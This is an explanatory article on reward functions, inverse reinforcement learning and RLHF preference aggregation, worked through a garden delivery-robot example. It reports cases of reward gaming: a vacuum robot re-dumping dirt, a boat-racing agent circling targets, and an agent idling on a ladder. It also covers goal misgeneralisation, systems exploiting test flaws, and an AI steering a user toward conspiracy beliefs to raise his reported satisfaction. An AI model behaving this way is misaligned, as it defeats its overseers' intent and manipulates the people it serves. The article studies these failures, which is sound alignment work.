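# Using an agent's reward function to predict its behaviour and align it with stakeholder preferences

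## What a reward function is and how it relates to behaviour

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about, with higher numbers for better results. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a robot, a simulated controller, a language model or a person. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, engineers supply the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In chess the numbers are obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). There is no obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats from earlier work.

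A reward function can also be estimated from observed behaviour, using methods now called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) formally introduced this problem to machine learning. Economists were already estimating the preferences behind people's sequences of choices by the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have since developed much the same mathematics.

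A reward function that fits an agent well can help predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has yet observed. Changing the reward should also change the agent's behaviour, and the aim is usually to bring that behaviour closer to what the agent's stakeholders prefer. Stakeholders include the agent's owners, its users and anyone else its actions affect.

### The basic terms, in a garden

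Suppose a delivery robot must carry a parcel to a front door, with a flower bed in the way. It receives a reward of 10 for the delivery and loses 1 for every step. Going straight across the bed takes 3 steps and incurs an extra penalty of $w$ for the flowers. Going around it takes 5 steps.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. In this garden every move succeeds, but on ice some would fail. The *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to a single step, from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The *return*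 is the sum of the discounted rewards along one run.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected discounted return, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as $J(\pi)$, is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the number that the reward function gives for the step taken at time $t$, and the expectation averages over the runs that the policy and the dynamics produce together.

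The robot's trip is short enough to ignore discounting and set $\gamma$ to 1. Crossing the flower bed then returns 10 − 3 − $w$, or 7 − $w$, and the detour returns 10 − 5, or 5, so the detour is better when $w$ exceeds 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the flower penalty falling on the second step, that threshold would rise to about 3.2, because the delivery reward arrives later on the detour and so counts for less.

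*Regret* is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible policy, measured by the reward function that correctly expresses the stakeholders' preferences. If the correct penalty for the flowers is 4, crossing is worth 3 and the detour is worth 5, so a robot that crosses has a regret of 2.

### How reward turns into choices

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward function requires an assumption about how the agent acts on that function. This assumption is the *choice model*, which Skalse and Abate call the "behavioural model".

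Perfect optimisation is the simplest choice model. The agent always takes an action with the highest expected return, so the robot goes round whenever $w$ exceeds 2, crosses whenever $w$ is below 2, and may do either at exactly 2. People make mistakes and have limited information, however, and much of the work on IRL therefore assumes noisy choice, also called Boltzmann choice:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}$$

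Here $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At the point where the robot's two routes divide, the formula reduces to the logistic function of $\beta(w-2)$:

$$P(\text{detour})=\frac{e^{5\beta}}{e^{5\beta}+e^{(7-w)\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w-2)}}$$

The chance that the robot takes the detour then works out as follows:

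| Charge $w$ | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 5 | Perfect optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% | never |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | either route |
| 3 | 62% | 73% | 99% | always |
| 6 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | always |

When $\beta$ is 0, the robot chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its behaviour approaches perfect optimisation. When choice is noisy, the size of the difference matters as well as its sign. A perfect optimiser behaves the same at a charge of 3 as at a charge of 6, while a noisy one crosses the bed less often as the charge rises.

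Economists and machine-learning researchers interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the agent optimises perfectly but also responds to things the observer cannot see. For example, it might occasionally walk through the flowers to avoid a puddle on the path. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the agent's choice probabilities match the formula above exactly. The machine-learning version gets the same probabilities by adding a bonus for unpredictability, or entropy, to the agent's reward, so the occasional walk through the flowers is a by-product of randomness.

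Skalse and Abate list the entropy version, maximal causal entropy, as a separate standard choice model. It can differ from Boltzmann choice when an agent faces several decisions in a row. The robot in the garden faces only one real decision, so the two models agree there.

### The training reward, the target reward and the reward that fits the behaviour

People use the word "reward" for several functions that may differ. The *training reward* is the signal that engineers used to train the agent. It exists as code or as a learned model, and anyone with access can inspect it. The *target reward* is the function that would correctly express the stakeholders' preferences, and nobody observes it directly. A trained policy also has a reward function that best describes what it does. An observer has to estimate this function from behaviour, and the estimate is called an *inferred reward*.

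*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a misspecified training reward. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The policy that earns the most reward repeatedly dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. The training reward describes this robot's behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't describe what the owner wanted.

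A policy can also depart from a sound training reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training doesn't favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects.

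Researchers have since measured the same effect in simulation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes an environment in which a simulated mouse is rewarded during training for reaching cheese, which is often near a dish. Some of the trained policies did poorly on levels that separate the cheese from the dish. To find out why, the researchers rescored the policies with a reward function never used in training, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching the dish. They also tested levels where both goals call for the same behaviour, and policies from every training method achieved a high return. The policies were therefore competent, and the poor scores came mainly from pursuing the dish.

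*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) calls this second kind of mismatch the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model that trains an agent and the reward the agent seems to optimise. The paper lists some mundane causes, including rewards that come too rarely, too little exploration and training that stalls early. The gap matters because differences that are invisible in training can show up later. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this argument about AI systems that exploit flaws in their tests. Such a system might be pursuing reward itself, or it might be following a set of habits that happened to score well, and the post predicts that these would lead to very different behaviour in deployment.

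We can describe any object's behaviour with a reward function if we put few enough restrictions on the function. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap actually does and 0 to anything else fits its behaviour perfectly but is useless. A reward function is a useful description only when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour and still accurate.

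The target reward may not exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no Markov reward function, meaning one that scores each step without reference to earlier history. Suppose a robot may patrol a garden clockwise or anticlockwise, so long as it never switches. If the reward depends only on position and move, and both directions are optimal everywhere, then switching between them is also optimal, whatever numbers the reward assigns. Stakeholders may also disagree, and then someone has to decide how to weigh their preferences before there is a single target. Leike and colleagues deliberately set that question aside, as does much of the technical literature.

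Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate the target reward from the owner's behaviour, or the reward that fits the robot from the robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that copying a person's reward directly into a machine would be a mistake. If a person's morning behaviour shows that they want coffee, a household robot should help them get it rather than want coffee itself.

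### What editing the reward does

Whether a change to the reward changes behaviour depends on the agent's design. A planner stores its knowledge of the world separately from its reward function, and works out what to do when it has to act. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, for example, an agent records that action 1 in state 3 has a 40% chance of leading to state 4, and separately records that arriving in state 4 is worth 10. If the delivery robot is a planner, it walks through the flowers when $w$ is 0, but goes round them on its next trip if $w$ is changed to 4.

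A trained network usually works differently. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the result is a policy that takes a position and outputs a move. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training has finished, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. If an engineer then changes $w$ from 0 to 4 in the training code, the robot's behaviour stays the same because the robot doesn't use that code. The weights contain no readable entry for $w$, so the engineer has to retrain the network for the new value to affect its behaviour.

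A network could in principle learn to plan internally, with an explicit objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues are mostly concerned with this possibility. Even in such a network, nobody would have written the objective down. It would be spread somewhere among the weights, and it could differ from the training reward.

Some agents fall in between. They store how often they expect to pass through each future state, and keep the value of those states separately. *Reward Bases* sets out the arithmetic:

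$$V = M r,\qquad M = I+\gamma T+\gamma^{2}T^{2}+\cdots$$

$T$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under the current policy, $r$ lists the reward of each state, and $V$ is the resulting value of each state. Multiplying the stored $M$ by an edited $r$ gives new values with no further learning. The equivalent in the garden is a count of what happens on each route. Crossing means one delivery, three steps and one trampled bed, while the detour means one delivery, five steps and no trampling. These counts stay the same when $w$ changes, and only the penalty for trampling has to be updated.

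*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* simulates such an agent. The agent first wandered a grid at random. The experimenters then repeatedly placed it on one square and rewarded it there, without letting it travel there from elsewhere. On the first test trial, the values it computed already favoured the shortest path to that square. The simplest learners, which store only the values themselves, fail tasks of this kind. The method handles some changes of reward but not others, because $M$ records where the old policy leads, and a new reward may require going somewhere else.

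### Why go through the reward at all

Changing the reward function does not by itself change how a trained network behaves. One could ignore the reward, record what the agent does, and train it to do something else. The case for using the reward goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy has to specify what to do in every state, while three numbers are enough to specify the delivery robot's reward.

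Knowing the reward function helps an observer predict behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose building work lengthens the detour from 5 steps to 7, so that its return falls to 3. A perfect optimiser now goes round only if $w$ exceeds 4. An observer who knows only that the robot has always gone round can't predict whether it will continue, but one who knows that $w$ is 3 can work out that it will start crossing the bed, for a return of 4.

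Economists use estimated preferences in this way. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past records could hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what buyers with the same preferences would do at other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, increased revenue and cut emissions. These results are simulated, and their accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

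The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust know of learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, too many for anyone to read as a summary of what drivers like. At this scale, the argument for using reward functions has to rest more on their transfer to new situations than on their brevity.

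Skalse and Abate prove that, when the choice model is one of the standard ones and is correct, a reward learned from behaviour is safe to use in the environment it came from but is not guaranteed to be safe in a new one. This does not contradict Ng and Russell, because their claim concerns the right reward function, while an observer recovers only one of many that fit the behaviour. For example, if a perfectly optimising robot takes the 5-step detour, this shows only that $w$ is at least 2. Values of 3 and 5 for $w$ explain its behaviour equally well, but they predict different routes once the detour takes 7 steps.

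These difficulties determine the order of the work. Someone first has to record what the stakeholders prefer, so that there is a standard to compare the agent's behaviour with. The next step is to estimate the agent's reward from its behaviour, then check whether other reward functions would fit as well and whether the agent departs from the assumed choice model. Language models need some methods of their own at this stage. The inferred reward then has to predict behaviour that was not used to estimate it. If it does, one can compare it with the recorded preferences and edit it where the two disagree. A planner can use the edited reward immediately, but a trained network needs another round of training, and someone has to watch for behaviour that scores well on the new reward but badly on the target.

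## Recording what the stakeholders prefer

Nobody can look up the target reward, so the first step is to collect evidence of what the stakeholders want. People usually supply it by comparing two behaviours, demonstrating the task, writing a reward function by hand, or stating principles in ordinary language.

### Four kinds of record

Comparisons are the easiest kind of feedback for people to give. A resident who cannot steer the delivery robot, and does not know what number to assign to a trampled tulip, can still watch two clips and pick the better one. But each answer carries little information. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, points out that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Response times and agreement between annotators give some indication of strength, but a noisy one. If a resident is torn between the flowers and a prompt delivery, and picks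 one only because an answer is required, the entry also looks the same as a firm choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that the hesitant choice and the firm one may not deserve the same moral authority.

A demonstration shows a whole sequence of choices, but it requires someone who can do the task. Methods that learn from demonstrations commonly assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so.

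A hand-written reward needs no data, and anyone can inspect it. But its designer has to assign a number to everything that matters, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* quotes a remark by Littman and colleagues about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall. Designers also like to add points for progress, which help an agent learn faster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall two cases where this went wrong. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same ones without finishing a lap. Another agent, learning to ride a bicycle, earned reward for getting closer to its destination and ended up riding around it.

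Stakeholders can read written principles and argue about them, and a principle can cover cases that nobody has demonstrated. But somebody has to apply it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite a finding by Buyl and colleagues that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and that their judgements often differ. (Developers can also derive scoring rubrics from such principles, which is a way of editing the reward.)

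### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each behaviour a score $u$ and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

This is the noisy choice model from the garden example, with $\beta = 1$ and two options. The probability that people pick A depends only on how far A's score is above B's, and it increases with that difference.

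To fit the scores, an algorithm adjusts them until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the answers people actually gave. If 60% of answers favour crossing the flower bed over the detour, the best-fitting score for crossing is higher than the detour's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, uses a network to compute the scores and then trains the chatbot to earn high ones. The behaviour being scored is usually one response to a prompt for a chatbot and a short fragment of a run for a robot. Most methods take the fragment's score to be the sum of the rewards in it.

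Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can matter a great deal for step-by-step rewards. When all the fragments have the same length, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step can fit the comparisons equally well, but the +1 reward gives a robot a reason never to reach the door.

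### What people judge when they compare fragments

Summing the rewards inside a fragment assumes that people judge it only by the reward the agent collects in it, called the *partial return*. Suppose one fragment shows the delivery robot taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, although most would surely pick the first.

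Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. For a fragment $\sigma$ they use its regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^{*}(s)$ is the best expected return available from state $s$, so each term measures how much return one step lost. Two steps towards the door lose nothing, while two steps in the wrong direction lose 4 because the robot has to walk back. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies as before, with the negative regret as the score. In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret.

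To test the idea, the researchers taught people the rewards in a delivery game and then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the road. The prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. With enough comparisons, rewards fitted under either assumption led to near-optimal driving. When data were scarce, rewards fitted under regret did so more often, even though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model.

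*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual method works even though it misdescribes people. When people judge decisions but the algorithm assumes they judge partial return, the fitted "reward" approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that maximises the exact advantage still behaves optimally. But a learned estimate contains errors, and if they make the advantages around a loop of states add up to more than zero, the agent gains by repeating the loop.

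What people base their judgements on also depends on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried displaying each fragment's partial return or regret, training people to use one or the other, and rewording the question. Displaying the figures moved answers towards the intended model, as did training, but rewording worked only for some models in some settings. Training people to use regret in one game had no significant effect on their answers in a second game, perhaps because the training tired them. People trained to use partial return followed that model more closely, but the rewards fitted to their answers did comparatively poorly. A record of preferences should therefore include the question and the instructions.

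### Scoring means as if they were ends

People often value a situation for what it leads to. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and might look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it can't tell from her choice alone which case applies.

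Their central example shows how harmful it can be to confuse the two. An agent starts in a waiting state, which has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of moving it to a preparatory state, which has a reward of $-1$ per step. It can stay there for any number of steps, or continue to the goal, which has a reward of $M$, and then return to waiting.

Suppose $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always heads for the goal earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the recorded reward gives the preparatory state 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value, because people see it as promising. By that record, staying there earns 5 per step, while continuing to the goal earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible. With a bonus of this size, this happens whenever $\varepsilon$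 is below 1/19.

This error can also arise when a reward is fitted to data. If people compare single steps by where they lead, but the algorithm assumes they are reporting immediate reward, then with unlimited data the fitted reward for a state equals its long-run value plus a constant. This is more dangerous than mistaking the advantage for the reward. An exact advantage is never positive, so an agent gains nothing by lingering, but an agent rewarded with a state's value receives it again on every step it spends there.

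The proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example. The failure occurs because the goal is hard to revisit and an intermediate state is easy to stay in, conditions that can also arise in other tasks. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### When stakeholders disagree

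Suppose ten residents share the garden. Six slightly prefer that the robot cross the bed, which is worth 1 to each. The other four strongly prefer the detour, which is worth 5 to each. If a unit of preference means the same for everyone, the total favours the detour by 20 to 6.

If all ten residents compare the routes and each picks their favourite, 60% of the pooled answers favour crossing, and the reward fitted to those answers favours it by about 0.4. The pooled answers don't show how much the other four care.

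If the residents answer noisily, their answers retain some of that information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the six chooses crossing 73% of the time and each of the four less than 1% of the time. Crossing then gets 44% of the answers, and the fitted reward favours the detour by 0.24. But once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes the answers. If the detour were worth 50 to each of the four, its lead would rise only to 0.25.

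With more than two options, pooling can also reverse the ranking of two options when a third is added. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the designers add a third option to the garden example, leaving the parcel at the gate. The six rank crossing first, the detour second and the gate last, while the four rank the detour first, the gate second and crossing last. Crossing wins 60% of its comparisons against either rival. The detour wins 40% against crossing and 100% against the gate, an average of 70%, so it now comes first. The ranking changed because the designers added the gate to the questionnaire, even though nobody ranks the gate first and nobody changed their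 mind about the two routes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as that of a "mythical user" and measure how badly it can serve real users. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a higher $\beta$ means that people's answers follow their utilities more reliably. If each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, or roughly 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, which can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

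Who answers also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask how strongly people feel and average the answers. This would favour the detour in the garden. But it gives the most weight to whoever reports the most extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate.

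Their own proposal keeps the spread of opinion by estimating a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new method cut this to 13% by judging each response by the low end of its range, though accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without that cautious rule, the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts, so someone still had to decide how to use the estimated spread.

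In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues fit several reward functions so that, for each pair of options, the share of functions giving one option the higher reward matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the garden, 60% of the functions would give the higher reward to crossing and 40% to the detour. This records the disagreement faithfully, but the robot still has to take one route on each trip.

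Other researchers change the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different loss functions, the formulas a model minimises in training, correspond to different voting rules, so designers can choose a rule deliberately. No rule has every desirable property. Nash learning from human feedback, for instance, searches for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, and Gölz and colleagues show that it achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. But if all ten residents pick their favourite route, the method selects crossing, which wins 60% of the votes.

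Other work tries to guarantee basic fairness properties. One is that the reward should rank A above B if everyone prefers A (*Pareto optimality*). Another is that it should rank each pair of options as the majority does, whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, though this would not help the four residents. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier findings that linear rewards, which score an option by a weighted sum of its features, can violate both properties even when they fit the data as well as possible. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model. Extending it to non-linear rewards and running it efficiently on large sets of options remain open problems.

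MaxMin-RLHF would help them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it as learning a mixture of rewards for different groups and then maximising the utility of the worst-off group. But people can profit by lying about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two labellers. Option A is worth 1/2 to each of them, while option B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. Honest answers lead to A, but the first labeller can get B by misreporting. Borda counting has the same weakness, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply.

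The people running the process have to decide whether the six mild preferences should outweigh the four strong ones, because none of these methods can settle that question. Their answer should determine which method they use.

### Preferences that one reward cannot express

Even a settled preference may not fit into one step-by-step reward, as the example of the patrolling robot showed. The same problem arises if the robot passes two flower beds on its round and the residents are equally happy with anything except crossing both. If a reward scores crossing neither bed, only the first or only the second equally, it must give crossing both the same score. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example with this structure. Designers can penalise each crossing, which makes all three acceptable behaviours score better than crossing both, though no longer equally. Alternatively, they can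 add to the robot's state a record of whether it has already crossed a bed. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task or reports that none exists.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study preferences that combine several rewards, such as safety and speed. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if the combination is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priority ("safety first, then speed"), judging a policy by its worst score, or maximising one reward once another passes a threshold. Strict priority fails because, with any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough increase in risk. The theorem also implies that a single reward built from different groups' rewards generally cannot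 express MaxMin-RLHF's goal of helping the worst-off group.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 5 to a coin toss between 11 and nothing, but an agent that maximises expected reward takes the coin toss, which averages 5.5. Changing the individual rewards does not solve this in general, because caution concerns the total over a whole run, which a step-by-step reward does not track. Requirements about what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, usually can't be expressed as a reward function either.

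These results concern the ranking of all policies. If the stakeholders only want one particular fixed policy, some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate consider the ranking more important because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. Where no single reward can do this, designers can keep the rewards separate and use algorithms built for several objectives.

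### Preferences that change

A record of preferences can also go out of date, and the agent itself can cause this by changing what people prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and score it −100. Once seeing them has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure +100. A system that maximises the satisfaction he reports at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

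Using Bob's original preferences prevents this, but the same rule would hold a person to views they had good reason to abandon. The researchers compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
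| Initial | Those held at the start | Locks old preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the AI doesn't alter their course | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and some manipulation pays off at once |
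| Privileged | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the "final" objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Planning over a shorter period removes some, but not all, incentives to manipulate people. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

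The researchers doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will cover changing preferences, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without one. It helps to date each record and note what contact the person had already had with the agent. If preferences later shift in the direction that earns the agent more reward, someone can compare the old and new answers and ask the person about the change before training on the new answers.

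## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Once the stakeholders' preferences are recorded, the next step is to estimate the reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. Suppose a resident watches the delivery robot for a season and finds that it takes the detour on 73% of its trips. The resident knows that the robot's reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, and wants to find the flower penalty $w$ that would explain how often it takes the detour.

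### The procedure

The observer first chooses which behaviour to study. It has to include situations where the possible rewards conflict, because a trip with no flowers in the way gives no information about $w$. Real records usually need cleaning too. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) estimated the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from GPS traces, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, too circular or too noisy.

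The next step is to choose the *features*, the quantities the reward may depend on. In the garden these are deliveries, steps and trampled beds. Ziebart and colleagues used 22, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so fitting means finding the weights. Leaving out a feature can distort the weights of the others. For example, if the robot avoids the bed because its wheels sink into wet soil, but wet soil is not among the features, the method may wrongly infer a penalty for trampling the bed.

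The observer then picks a choice model, which here is Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ (a wrong $\beta$ would give a wrong $w$). The fitting takes one line. The chance of a detour is the logistic function of $w-2$, and setting it to 0.73 gives

$$w = 2+\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 3.0$$

Finally, someone has to check whether the result is plausible. This is easy here, because an estimate of 3 means that the robot avoids trampling the bed as strongly as it avoids three extra steps. Ziebart and colleagues converted their weights into seconds of driving to make them easy to check too. They found, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

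The calculation was easy because the robot faces one decision and only one weight is unknown. The methods below handle long sequences of decisions and many weights.

### Maximum margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an agent that behaves optimally and describes every reward function consistent with its policy. If the reward depends only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in a few lines. The action $a_1$ that the policy takes must lead to next states at least as valuable as those any other action $a$ leads to:

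$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V^{\pi}(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, and so do many others. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. For a robot that always takes the detour, the margin is $5-(7-w)$, or $w-2$. It grows without limit with $w$, so the method also needs a cap on the size of the reward. If the penalty is capped at 10, the method returns $w = 10$, a value set by the cap rather than by the robot's behaviour.

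Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method a different target. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert's, whatever the expert's weights are. For this they used *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under a policy:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

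Here $\phi$ lists the features of a state and $\theta$ lists their weights. Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations earn nearly the same return under any weights of limited size, so it is enough to match the expert's. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Average the features over the expert's demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights, with a total length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
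3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Finally, the algorithm mixes the policies on its list by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

In the garden, the features are (deliveries, steps, trampled beds). Crossing gives (1, 3, 1), the detour gives (1, 5, 0), and the observed robot averages (1, 4.46, 0.27). If the algorithm starts with crossing, the weights that give the observed robot the widest margin over it are about (0, 0.89, −0.45). The detour is the better of the two routes under these weights, so the algorithm adds it to the list. No weights now give the observed robot a higher score than both routes, so the algorithm stops with a policy that takes the detour 73% of the time.

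The robot's behaviour matches the expert's exactly, but the inferred weights reward it for every step it takes. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee concerns performance and that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward function. The algorithm is therefore good for copying a skill but poorly suited to learning what to edit in the reward function.

They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and rewards between −1 and 1, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrations is at least

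$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

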